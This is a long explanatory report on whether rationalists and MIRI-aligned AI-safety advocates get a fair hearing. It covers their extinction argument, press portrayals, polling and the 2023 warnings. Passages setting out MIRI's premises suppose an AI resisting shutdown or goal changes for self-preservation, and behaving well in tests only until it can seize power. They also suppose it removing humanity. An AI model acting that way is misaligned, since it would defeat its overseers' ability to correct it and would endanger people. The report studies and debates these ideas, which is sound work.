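# Are the rationalists and AI-safety advocates dismissed as doomers without a hearing?

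## The rationalist community, its argument about AI, and what counts as dismissing it

The rationalist community is a loose movement of people who study probability theory and the psychology of common errors in order to reason better. It grew out of the blog posts of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, and its main meeting place is LessWrong, a web forum he started in 2009. Many members think that advanced AI may well kill everyone, and they complain that critics answer them with labels instead of arguments.

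### The people, 2000 to 2026

In 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to speed up the development of advanced AI, but he then came to fear the technology. By 2005 the institute was working in Silicon Valley on the risks, which most scientists in the field then ignored. It has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, since 2013. The community's other well-known writer is a Bay Area psychiatrist who writes as Scott Alexander. He has blogged since 2013, first at Slate Star Codex and now at Astral Codex Ten.

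The rationalists overlap with effective altruism, a movement named in 2011 that tries to do the most good using evidence and calculation. Effective altruism pays for much AI-safety work. Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to the movement, gave MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, about $2.1 million in 2019 and another $7.7 million in 2020. The rationalists also overlap with the AI companies. Peter Thiel, a MIRI donor, met a founder of the AI company DeepMind at a MIRI event and became the company's first investor. Evan Hubinger, who heads alignment science at Anthropic, used to work at MIRI. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, refused to sign its non-disclosure agreement, and later wrote the scenario *AI 2027* (2025) with Alexander's help. Some people who warn about AI therefore also build it, which complicates any charge about their motives.

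MIRI grew more pessimistic in the 2020s. In April 2022 Yudkowsky announced on LessWrong, nominally as an April Fool's joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity" (recounted in Jakub Kraus, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, 2025). The following year MIRI turned toward policy and public communication. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

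In September 2026 Hubinger wrote on X that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10 percent within a decade. The economist and columnist Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, called the term p(doom) "suddenly mainstream". It means a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or an equally permanent disaster.

### The argument in five premises

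The fullest short statement of the case is MIRI's *The Problem*, from February 2025. Slightly recast, its five headings are these:

1. AI progress will not stop at the human level, and superintelligence (AI that is better than the best humans at nearly every mental task) could arrive soon.
2. A superintelligence will pursue goals.
3. With anything like present methods, those goals will not be the ones its makers intended.
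4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would have reason to remove humanity, and would be able to.
5. Only a worldwide halt, lasting until researchers know how to build such a system safely, can avert this.

Premises 1 to 4 make a forecast and premise 5 is a policy. Someone can accept the forecast and reject the policy.

MIRI's researchers support premise 1 with the record of narrow systems. Within a year, programs that play the board game Go went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. The researchers add that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and that an AI system able to do AI research could speed up its own improvement. When *The Problem* appeared on LessWrong in August 2025, a reader questioned how quickly AI passes humans once it can compete with them at all. When someone suggested the softer wording "within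 just a handful of years", the reader answered that this would substantially complicate the argument for an AI takeover. Part of premise 1 has since become less hypothetical. In the cautionary story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the dangerous system can solve the Riemann hypothesis, long the most famous open problem in mathematics. AI proved it in 2026, and Vitalik Buterin's *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) compares that proof with the chatbots of 2024 to show how fast the field is moving.

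Premise 2 does not require machines to have feelings. The chess program Stockfish has no desires in the human sense, yet it keeps working toward a win, changing its plans when its opponent blocks them. According to the argument, long projects in a messy world need the same persistence, so companies that want AI to complete them will end up building AI that persists.

Premise 3 concerns alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. Engineers train a modern AI system rather than writing it line by line. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system's behaviour scores well, and nobody can read its goals from those numbers. MIRI's researchers compare this with evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but produced humans who like sugar and fat and invented junk food. The researchers also argue that a system may behave well in tests because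 it has no chance of seizing power. Its makers can then learn little from the tests about what it would do with a real chance, and once it had that chance, a mistake could be impossible to correct.

The motive in premise 4 comes from instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. Whatever a system is trying to achieve, it will do better if nobody switches it off or rewrites its goals, and humans might try both. Humans also use matter and energy that the system could use for something else. To picture its abilities, MIRI's researchers suggest imagining at least a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times normal speed. Premise 5 follows if all this is right. The researchers want governments to create an "off switch" by tracking the relevant hardware and confining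 advanced AI work to monitored sites, and then to use it.

Kraus, who reviewed the book for the national-security site Lawfare, raises objections to premises 3 and 4. Against premise 3, Kraus argues that engineers, unlike evolution, can pause training to check for problems and correct them, and that AI systems might speed up alignment research before they become dangerous. Against premise 4, Kraus argues that intelligence is not the same as power. Cheap AI monitors and better laboratory security would hinder a rogue system, and billions of other AI agents might too. Kraus also doubts that the world will fail to respond to the danger. Accidents could alarm governments early, and if abilities rise in small steps, the safety methods that work on one generation may carry over to the next. Kraus thinks it is too early for either side to declare victory.

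### Disagreement inside the community

Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain that superintelligence, if anyone builds it soon, will cause human extinction. MIRI's research leadership puts the probability above 90 percent unless governments act aggressively and soon, and Yudkowsky once told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5 percent chance of being killed by AI. Few of their allies go so far. Alexander has given odds between one in five and one in three. His Astral Codex Ten post *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (March 2023) collected other people's estimates. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson said 2 percent, the philosopher William MacAskill 3 percent, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano 10 to 20 percent. The average person working on alignment said about 30 percent.

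These figures do not all measure the same thing. Hubinger's covers a decade, while MIRI's depends on what governments do. Such details are easily lost. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Amanda Shendruk (2026) quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly but changes it to "by 2030" a few lines later.

People who use the same argument can reach very different probabilities. If the forecast needs all of premises 1 to 4, its probability is the product of the probabilities of each premise, given that the earlier ones hold. Someone who puts every premise at 70 percent arrives at 24 percent overall (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). Someone who puts each at 40 percent arrives at under 3 percent, and reaching 90 percent requires being about 97 percent sure of every premise. MIRI's researchers would object to this set-up because they think most of the goals a superintelligence might have lead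 to catastrophe, by many different routes, so doubt about the details should lower the estimate only a little.

The differences have practical consequences, as a public dispute in November 2026 showed. Alexander had criticized a position he named SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Its supporters hold that companies worried about alignment should stop building whether or not their rivals do, and that worried employees should quit. Alexander's first choice is a pause that everyone joins, including governments. His second is a pause that the most safety-minded companies negotiate among themselves. If that fails too, he wants them to stay ahead and use their lead for safety work. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) replied that anyone who goes on building something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason. Yet Mowshowitz also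 wants a global pause, and accepts that much of humanity's chance may depend on plans for a world without one. They disagree about how SURA would affect those plans. Alexander thinks it would wreck them, while Mowshowitz expects, without being sure, that reasonable forms of it would help even without a global pause.

Others were harsher. Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum and a past donor to MIRI, counts Alexander among his top five heroes but still found the plan of staying ahead functionally the same as that of openly domineering nationalists. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI-safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) accused Alexander of arguing against a strawman, since a company could pause on condition that others follow and resume training if they do not. In December, Ben Pace (2026) wrote in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* that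 many people, himself included, found Alexander's position "deeply distasteful and morally wrong".

This gives critics a fair complaint too. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that they want to engage but can find "no single text that unifies the AI safety community". The five premises only partly solve this problem, because an objection to Yudkowsky's near-certainty may not apply to Alexander's estimate of one in four. Anyone who says that a critic has missed the argument ought to specify whose version of it they mean.

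### The word "doomer"

The word "doomer" is older than the argument about AI. By 2008 people were using it on internet forums about peak oil, where members expected society to collapse once oil production began to fall, and some called themselves doomers. In 2018 users of the message board 4chan drew the Doomer as a cartoon of a man in his twenties who had given up. The next year an essay by the novelist Jonathan Franzen brought the term into arguments about climate. In AI, effective accelerationists use it most freely as an insult. They want technological progress without restraint and call their opponents "doomers" or "decels" (short for decelerationists).

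That history makes the label hurtful, because it suggests despair and most of the people it now covers are campaigning for something. But insiders use it too, usually for people gloomier than themselves, as in Alexander's 2023 title and the LessWrong post *I believe some AI doomers are overconfident*. Critics who use the word may also offer arguments. Richard Hanania's *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction* gives reasons for doubt but still allows a 4 percent chance both that AI wipes humanity out and that people can do something about it, which he considers high enough to justify working on the problem. The line under the headline of *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), by the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, accepts that the dangers of AI are real and adds that "doomerism may be counterproductive". Pinker treats AI safety and AI doom as separate subjects, but many of the people he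 criticises would call preventing doom the main task of AI safety.

### Four kinds of reply

Suppose that a MIRI researcher publishes an article in defence of premise 3 and four readers respond. These readers are invented.

The first writes, "The doomers are at it again." This is a label-only reply, one that names or mocks the speaker or the view without giving a reason.

Another writes, "MIRI raises its money by frightening people, so I discount whatever it publishes." This gives a reason, but it is a reason to distrust the speaker. A source-based reply is one that gives such a reason, whether it concerns the speaker's motive, record or associates.

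A third reader argues that computers cannot hate, and so would never want to harm anyone. This reply gives a reason about AI, but it is mistargeted, meaning that it argues against a version of the argument the researcher does not hold. MIRI's researchers write that extinction would require only indifference from the machine, not malice.

The last reader argues that engineers can test and correct each system before they build the next, so its goals will be close enough to the intended ones. This is a premise-level reply, because it disputes a premise or an inference that the authors do hold.

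These categories are this report's own, and neither side of the dispute uses them. They describe what a reply addresses, whether or not the reply is good. The last reader may be wrong, since tests on a weak system may not carry over to a strong one, and the reader who distrusts MIRI's fundraising may have a point. A single text can also fall under more than one category. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), Alexander calls Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable" and also goes through Pinker's arguments one at a time.

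The complaint, in these terms, is that prominent critics mostly stop at labels, at the character of the source, or at a version of the argument nobody defends, and that few of them dispute a premise. Evidence can bear on this. The complaint would be stronger if eminent sceptics did not know the argument, and weaker if many well-known critics stated a premise fairly and gave reasons against it, or if people who had studied the case for weeks remained unpersuaded. The treatment would also look less like a special injustice if the community's members treated critics, and one another, in the same way. Irving's charge against Alexander is a small piece of evidence on that last point.

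Neither disagreement nor praise by itself shows whether someone has considered the argument. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) lists Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon among those who praised the book, but people can praise an argument without examining it, just as they can mock one. A single post is also weak evidence, because a critic who writes "doomers" on social media may have answered the premises at length elsewhere. A fair test has to include the critic's other writing.

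## How the press portrays the community and what the public thinks

Newspapers and essayists have written about the rationalists at length, but much of that writing concerns race, religion, sex and money rather than AI. Some of it is well documented, and members of the community accept parts of it. The general public has barely heard of the community, but many people think AI could end humanity.

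### The *New York Times* and Slate Star Codex, 2021

In early 2020 Scott Alexander learned that the *New York Times* was preparing an article on his blog, Slate Star Codex. In *Statement on New York Times Article*, Alexander recalls that the paper pitched it as a story about his early warnings of the coronavirus and planned to print his surname, which he had kept off the blog. He did not want his psychiatric patients to read his daily thoughts, and he feared stalkers. He deleted the blog in protest, and 513,000 people read the post he put in its place. By the time the article appeared in February 2021, he had left his job and started blogging again under his real name.

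Alexander answered four of the article's charges, none of which concerned AI. The reporter, Cade Metz, had associated him with Charles Murray, whose book *The Bell Curve* proposed a link between race and IQ. The article also mentioned his comparison of some feminists to Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, and portrayed him as a poor ally to women in technology with ties to right-wing figures such as Peter Thiel. Alexander says he once exchanged about two sentences with Thiel at a party.

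Metz caused the most anger by writing that Alexander had "aligned himself with Charles Murray" in one post, then going straight on to Murray's views about race. The post was about poverty. In it Alexander agreed with Murray in doubting that a 55-year-old truck driver could learn to code and in supporting a guaranteed income. ZMD put this objection to Metz in March 2024, on behalf of annoyed rationalists, in *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Slate Star Codex*. Metz replied that what he had written was true, and that Alexander and the community often discussed such subjects.

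The sentence may be literally true, but it would lead a reader to conclude, wrongly, that the post endorsed Murray on race. After the article came out, however, screenshots spread of a private 2014 email, attributed to Alexander, that treated some claims about race and intelligence as plausible. Alexander declined to discuss the email with the newsletter Newcomer. Topher Brennan, who had posted the screenshots, told Newcomer they were "100% real".

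Scott Aaronson (2021), in *A grand anticlimax*, took the article's thesis to be that rationalism is a "gateway drug" to dangerous beliefs. He partly accepted this, because some people who are taught to think for themselves will think bad things, but he considers the benefit worth the risk. A reporter could also check the thesis. The article portrayed the journalist Kelsey Piper as worried that discussing both critics and supporters could be unfair, but Piper told ZMD that she had suggested looking at the blog's annual reader survey to see whether the blog was leading people toward right-wing extremism.

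Not every outsider sided with the paper or with Alexander. The journalist who writes Slow Boring called the article terrible but found Alexander's explanation, that the paper was punishing him for his protest, too conspiratorial. Rationalists do not object to every portrayal. ZMD considered two *New Yorker* articles, from 2020 and 2024, much fairer. Aaronson, in *Book Review*, called *The AI Does Not Hate You* "a triumph". The British journalist Tom Chivers based that book on conversations with many of the people in it.

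### "An argument based on faith", 2025

Metz returned to the subject on 4 August 2025, this time with AI at the center, in an article about Lighthaven, the rationalists' conference campus in Berkeley. He wrote of members' "near-religious concerns about A.I." In the audio commentary, he said that many in Silicon Valley expect AI to match the human brain soon, and called this "an argument based on faith".

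Eight days later, ZMD challenged both phrases in *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Lighthaven*. ZMD pointed out that rationalists had written hundreds of thousands of words of argument. ZMD also cited a finding by the testing group METR that the length of tasks AI models can complete, measured by how long a human would need, was doubling every seven months. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology, had put the danger above 50 percent, and ZMD noted that he had not relied on Harry Potter fan fiction, such as the long and popular work Yudkowsky wrote.

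Metz replied that nobody knew how to get from existing systems to ones that could destroy humanity, and that trend lines sometimes slow down or stop. He added that METR had found that AI tools slowed programmers down, and that many of Hinton's own students disagreed with him. These replies address the premises of the argument, mostly the claim that superintelligence could arrive soon. ZMD told Metz that the article would have been great if it had included them. Metz could therefore give reasons for doubt, but the phrases ZMD objected to gave readers a label instead of those reasons.

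The religious comparison has a basis. In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, the software engineer Ian Duncan (2026) describes the Secular Solstice of December 2025, when nearly five hundred people filled a Berkeley music hall for a ceremony about the possible end of humanity. The ceremony included liturgical readings, a choir of 28 and chandeliers that dimmed one by one. The organiser, Raymond Arnold, helps run LessWrong and has described himself, in earnest, as a "village priest". Metz also told ZMD that members use religious language themselves. One commenter on the interview added that many *Times* readers are religious and would not take "near-religious" as an insult.

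Still, people who hold ceremonies about a belief did not necessarily arrive at it by faith. They could have reached it by calculation and then found that singing together helped them live with it.

Other writers go further in comparing the community to a religion or cult. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) reports the philosopher Émile Torres's view that doomers and accelerationists belong to the same futuristic faith. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* replies to Torres that atheists have long looked for meaning in improving the world, which it calls "perfectly natural and not especially sinister". SE Gyges made the bluntest version of the comparison in October 2026, in *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California*, claiming that everyone else in the field is in effect a smokescreen for the Berkeley group and its ideas. That theory does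 not easily explain people like Hinton, who came to worry about AI in a different way.

The members who commented on ZMD's two interviews were also harsh about Metz. They called him a scoundrel and a bully, and argued over whether stupidity or malice better explained his behaviour. One warned that talking to him only trained him to attack the community more skilfully. A few disagreed, including one who thought that no newspaper could sensibly write about a man and withhold a surname that took five minutes to find. Most of the hostile comments were about Metz's character and motives, although the community complains when its critics focus on these.

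### Roko's basilisk, FTX and the Zizians

Three episodes come up again and again when people write about the community's reputation.

The oldest of these stories is Roko's basilisk. In 2010 a LessWrong user named Roko suggested that a future superintelligence, even a benevolent one, might punish people who had known it was possible but had not helped build it, because the threat of punishment would lead people to build it sooner. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the topic for years, which made the idea famous. In 2014 *Slate* retold the story as "the most terrifying thought experiment of all time". Yudkowsky has said that he did not believe the argument, and that he deleted the post because nobody should publish an idea that they themselves think will harm its readers.

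The basilisk story gives the wrong idea of why rationalists fear AI. MIRI's argument is about a machine that is indifferent to people, but a reader who knows only the basilisk will think the worry is about a vengeful one.

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the most famous donor to effective altruism, and a year later a jury convicted him of fraud. The scandal gave people a reason to distrust the movement's judgement of character and its comfort with large sums from a single donor. It had no bearing on claims about what AI systems will do. Moss, Jamie E and Sleegers (2024), in *Updates on Community Health Survey Results*, report that members' satisfaction with the community, on a scale from 1 to 10, fell from 6.99 shortly after the collapse to 6.77 a year later. The drop is small, and its timing suggests that the initial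 shock was not the only cause.

The Zizians were a small group around a blogger known as Ziz, who came out of the Bay Area rationalist scene and turned against it. In 2019, Ziz and three others protested at a retreat for alumni of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs the community's workshops. The group became national news in January 2025, when a US Border Patrol agent died in a shootout in Vermont with two people tied to it. Duncan counts six deaths linked to its members. He traces the group's theories directly to rationalist teaching, according to the editors' summary of a Chinese translation, Huxiu's *性、AI与末日浩劫* (2026). Most rationalists would say that a sect that protested against them is poor evidence of what they believe. But the case supports a more modest worry, that a community that values following an argument wherever it leads will attract some people whose reasoning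 leads them to violence.

Rationalists complained that Metz's 2025 piece made them look like a cult, while the San Francisco site SFist (2025) thought it was too kind because it never mentioned the Zizians, "the probably actual cult that spun out of their group". SFist speculated that a rationalist had called in a favour at the *Times*.

### Ian Duncan's essay, September 2026

Duncan published *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* on 16 September 2026, eight days after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction. Duncan wanted to explain to friends and family who was giving these warnings. Besides the Solstice and the Zizians, the essay, which takes about 49 minutes to read, covers workshops that former participants describe as coercive, a program for breeding smarter children that an AI institute promoted, and the love affairs that connect organisations now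 asking for the public's trust. It also discusses a blogger who wanted to abolish democracy and whose ideas, Duncan writes, reached the vice president's office.

Little of the essay is about the AI argument itself, and none of its eleven chapter titles refers to it. Duncan sums up MIRI's central worry in a couple of sentences and, in Huxiu's translation, grants that it has held up better than most founding prophecies. His conclusion is about institutions. As Huxiu's editors summarise it, Coxon may well be sincere, but the people who evaluate AI and the people they evaluate belong to one circle of forty or fifty acquaintances, with no rules to keep their interests apart. The proposed remedies are compulsory disclosure of interests, independent replication and outside supervision. Someone could accept all of this and still think MIRI is right about AI.

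Many readers objected that the essay was one long ad hominem. Duncan (2026), in *Who Owns the Machines?*, replied in October that it had indeed been about the messengers. He argues that the movement makes two claims, which need different kinds of scrutiny. One is that its people should be trusted to keep AI safe, and he calls looking into the record of someone who asks for such a position "a reference check". His main evidence is CFAR's admission that it had lent legitimacy to a man facing credible allegations of abusing two former partners, and had failed to respond adequately. To show how small the Bay Area is, Duncan calculates that an engineer who changes jobs every few years has about 600 colleagues in a decade. If each of them has another 600, that makes 360,000, roughly the region's whole engineering workforce. He concedes that the sum ignores overlap, so the engineer's reach is smaller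 and people within any one scene are more entangled.

The other claim is that AI will very likely kill everyone, and Duncan argues against it on the merits. He says that the danger, like a planet-killing asteroid, deserves somebody's attention but is too improbable to base a civilisation's policy on. He calls the published probabilities "vibes with a percent sign" because there is no base rate to check them against. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats such numbers as measurements, but without a base rate Duncan cannot know that the danger is improbable either.

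Duncan's better point is that although rationalists look prescient for predicting early that AI would become powerful, this does not make them right about what it will do. Plenty of people in 1995 foresaw that the internet would be enormous, and some of them were equally sure that it would bring a golden age of informed democracy. Duncan is responding here to a premise of the rationalists' argument, which someone who judged him by the September essay alone would have missed.

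### Who has heard of these people

The best available figures, which concern effective altruism, suggest that this coverage has reached few Americans. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to that movement, surveyed about 5,600 US adults between February and April 2025. Twelve percent claimed to have heard of effective altruism, but 8 percent claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had made up. When asked to explain what effective altruism meant, only between 1 and 2 percent showed that they knew of it. About as many people claimed to have heard of the philosophers William MacAskill and Nick Bostrom, both famous within the movement, as of an invented name.

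Most of those who did know of effective altruism liked it, with 65 to 70 percent holding a positive view and 20 to 28 percent a negative one. FTX seems to have hurt the movement's reputation somewhat, since people who had heard of the exchange rated effective altruism at 4.4 on average, against 5.6 among those who had not. But people who follow financial scandals probably differ from the rest in other ways, which may explain the difference. Among people who had never heard of the movement, 57 percent reacted well to a short description that named AI as one of its concerns, and only 7 percent reacted badly.

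So most Americans cannot be dismissing the warnings because of what they have read about Berkeley. They have not read it.

### How many people fear extinction

Pollsters had asked about the danger itself in several ways before Coxon resigned. YouGov asked a very large sample about it in 2023, then asked another question for Yahoo News in October 2025. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports the results of the Yahoo News poll. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a later poll of voters. The Existential Risk Observatory, which works to raise awareness of the danger, has repeated a small survey since 2022.

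| Source | When | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 2023 | 20,810 US adults | How concerned are you that AI will end the human race? | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| SmarterArticles | October 2025 | 1,770 US adults | How likely is AI to destroy humanity? | 53% very or somewhat likely |
| The Argument | 29 May to 3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | How likely is human extinction because of AI? | 27% likely |
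| Existential Risk Observatory | August 2026 | 300 US adults | Which three events could most probably cause human extinction within 100 years? | 34% named AI |

People can be "concerned" about something they consider unlikely because it would be so terrible, so the 2023 figure does not mean that 46 percent expected human extinction. The two polls that asked about likelihood differ by a factor of two, which is a reason not to rely on either poll alone.

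Only the Observatory's respondents had to think of AI for themselves. The share who did was 7 percent in December 2022, 15 percent in April 2024 and 24 percent in December 2025, and it later reached 34 percent. The Observatory calls its method rough and says some participants do not take the questions seriously. With 300 people, sampling error alone is about five points either way, but a rise from 7 to 34 percent is much too large to be chance.

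Few voters who think AI is likely to cause extinction treat it as a political priority. In The Argument's poll, only 6 percent of voters named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI off that list, while only about 2 percent thought it likely and included AI. Lakshya Jain, who directs the magazine's political data, thinks the danger will stay theoretical for voters until they see effects in their own lives. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) concludes that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public action because people avoid thinking about death, have a poor intuition for exponential growth, and hear nothing in the messages that relates to their own lives.

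The wider public is wary of AI. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 adults from June and July 2026, in which 39 percent expected AI to have a bad effect on the country over the next ten years and 18 percent expected a good one. Sixty-eight percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 8 percent said it had done too much. Among Republicans, 58 percent said too little, as did 63 percent of the heaviest users. In an earlier survey by Rethink Priorities, every age group leaned against accelerating AI and toward seeing it as a significant danger.

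The public in these polls is not dismissive. The ridicule comes mainly from people who write about the community or argue with it, and who know it far better than the average voter. It is harder to say how common ridicule is among commentators and officials, because these polls did not sample them separately. One hint about the technology industry comes from YouGov, which by March 2026 had asked Americans whether they worried that "a technology", not necessarily AI, would end the human race. Forty-three percent of people who had ever worked in technology were concerned, compared with 41 percent of everyone, though they were also somewhat more likely to say they were not concerned (51 percent against 45).

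These polls also can't show whether the community's reputation makes its warnings less believable, because none of the questions in the table attributes the warning to anyone. To find out, a researcher would have to show randomly assigned groups the same warning and change only the name on it, from a MIRI researcher to, say, a Nobel laureate or a company executive. If the groups believed it equally, the cult stories would matter less to the public than rationalists fear.

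## The 2023 extinction warnings and the charge that they distract from present harms

Three public warnings about AI appeared within ten weeks in the spring of 2023: an open letter, a magazine article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, and a one-sentence statement. Some of the sharpest objections came from AI ethics researchers, who study the harm that AI systems already do. They said that talk of extinction draws attention away from that harm. Two political scientists have since tested part of this causal claim.

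### From the pause letter to the extinction statement

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the first of the warnings, the letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, on 22 March 2023. The signatories, who eventually numbered 31,810, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose the pause if the companies would not agree quickly. The letter's four central questions are about propaganda, lost jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace humanity, and losing control of civilisation. The signatories also wanted watermarks on AI-made media, independent audits, and legal liability for harm.

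Yudkowsky thought the letter understated the danger. In *TIME* he called for a moratorium that was "indefinite and worldwide", and wrote that the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI under present conditions was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, LessWrong's copy of the article, calls for governments to enforce the moratorium by shutting down the large computer clusters, tracking every specialised chip sold, and being willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike.

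Peter Doocy of Fox News raised both texts at the White House press briefing on 30 March. The press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, answered the question about the letter soberly, saying that the administration had published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights the previous October and that a "comprehensive process" was under way. Doocy then quoted the line about everyone on Earth dying and asked, "Would you agree that does not sound good?" The White House transcript records laughter at this point and three more times before the exchange ends. Jean-Pierre laughed as well, and thanked Doocy "for the drama". The next reporter apologised for moving to "a little more serious topic", an American journalist held in Russia.

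Some of the laughter was probably for Doocy's deadpan understatement, since Jean-Pierre remarked on his delivery. But he also asked her to assess the claim ("It sounds crazy. But is it?"), and she repeated that there was a process. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* lists the five principles of the blueprint she kept mentioning: safe and effective systems, protection from discrimination by algorithms, data privacy, notice and explanation, and human alternatives. These mostly concern harms that AI was already causing. So on this occasion she answered a warning about extinction with a plan for present harms, which is the reverse of what the ethics researchers feared.

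The third warning, published on 30 May, said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. A preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), said that it "can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks and that the organisers had kept the statement short to open up discussion.

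Getting a hearing for warnings about extinction from AI became easier in 2023. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper on how the public discusses risk, mentions that the subject came up in the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament before the British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November.

### The replies from AI ethics

The first citation in the pause letter's notes is "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models. Its listed authors, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, criticised the letter. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with several of its recommendations, including watermarking, which they had proposed themselves, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed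 these. According to the summary of *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* on the site of DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, harms from AI "follow from the acts of people and corporations", so regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

They also objected to the letter's source. They associated the Future of Life Institute with longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics. *Ethicists fire back at 'AI Pause' letter* quotes them calling longtermism "a dangerous ideology". Mitchell made a similar complaint in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, which notes that Elon Musk's foundation is a major donor to the institute. She said the letter served the institute's supporters "by treating a lot of questionable ideas as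 a given". Her remark about supporters targets the letter's source, but the rest is a fair criticism of the text. The letter raises the question of whether to build minds that might replace humanity without arguing that anyone could build them, and leaves the arguments to works cited in its notes.

Other replies came from outside that group. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, answered Hinton's warnings in mid-May by urging readers to recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and to attend to today's problems. "Sci-fi" is a label, but they also had a grievance that rationalists would recognise, since experts had been warning about AI's present risks for years. In Scientific American, Alex Hanna and Bender listed present risks including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing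 and health care. AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* uses the label in its headline, but it goes through the letter's risks and accepts that misinformation, effects on work and safety are all real problems, though not in the way the letter implies.

The most searching of these replies, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), appeared a day after the extinction statement. It argues that if the signatories think existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut their data centers and hand everything to governments. If they don't think so, it argues, the danger is less pressing than war in Ukraine or climate change. This is awkward for an executive who signed and went on building, but not for Yudkowsky, who two months earlier had demanded that the data centers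 close. A signatory could also answer that the danger is some years away but that preparing for it will take just as long.

The influential scientific journal *Nature* took the critics' side in June. *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* gives two reasons. The idea of an all-powerful machine makes nations compete to have it, which encourages investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. It also lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. Both reasons concern the effects of the warnings, not whether they are true. The claim about regulation also fits poorly with the pause letter, whose signatories asked for new regulators with power over AI companies, although a warning can have effects its signatories did not want.

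*Big bang, low bar* is partly a reply to this editorial. Its title refers to the principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. An editor who wants to drop the subject therefore has to argue that extinction is extremely unlikely, and calling it "tomorrow's" problem doesn't do that. A weakness of the principle is that any large enough disaster gets a hearing, however flimsy the reasoning behind it. The principle justifies examining the claim but doesn't determine how much attention the claim should get afterwards.

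### The TESCREAL paper

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres turned the complaint about ideology into a full theory. TESCREAL is an acronym for seven overlapping movements and beliefs:

- Transhumanism: people should use technology to enhance themselves, for example to live indefinitely.
- Extropianism: humanity should settle space and create, or become, new kinds of minds.
- Singularitarianism: humans will create a superhuman intelligence fairly soon.
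- Cosmism: a close relative of extropianism.
- Rationalism.
- Effective altruism.
- Longtermism.

In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres uses the term "TESCREAL" to explain the quarrel between accelerationists and doomers, who Torres says have common origins.

*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a paper published in the journal *First Monday* in 2024, traces the wish to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system able to do most kinds of mental work) back to eugenics. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises the history in two waves. The first began with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century, tried to improve the human stock by controlling who had children, and faded in the 1970s. The second arose in the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to make improvement possible within a single generation. Its supporters say they do not share their predecessors' prejudices.

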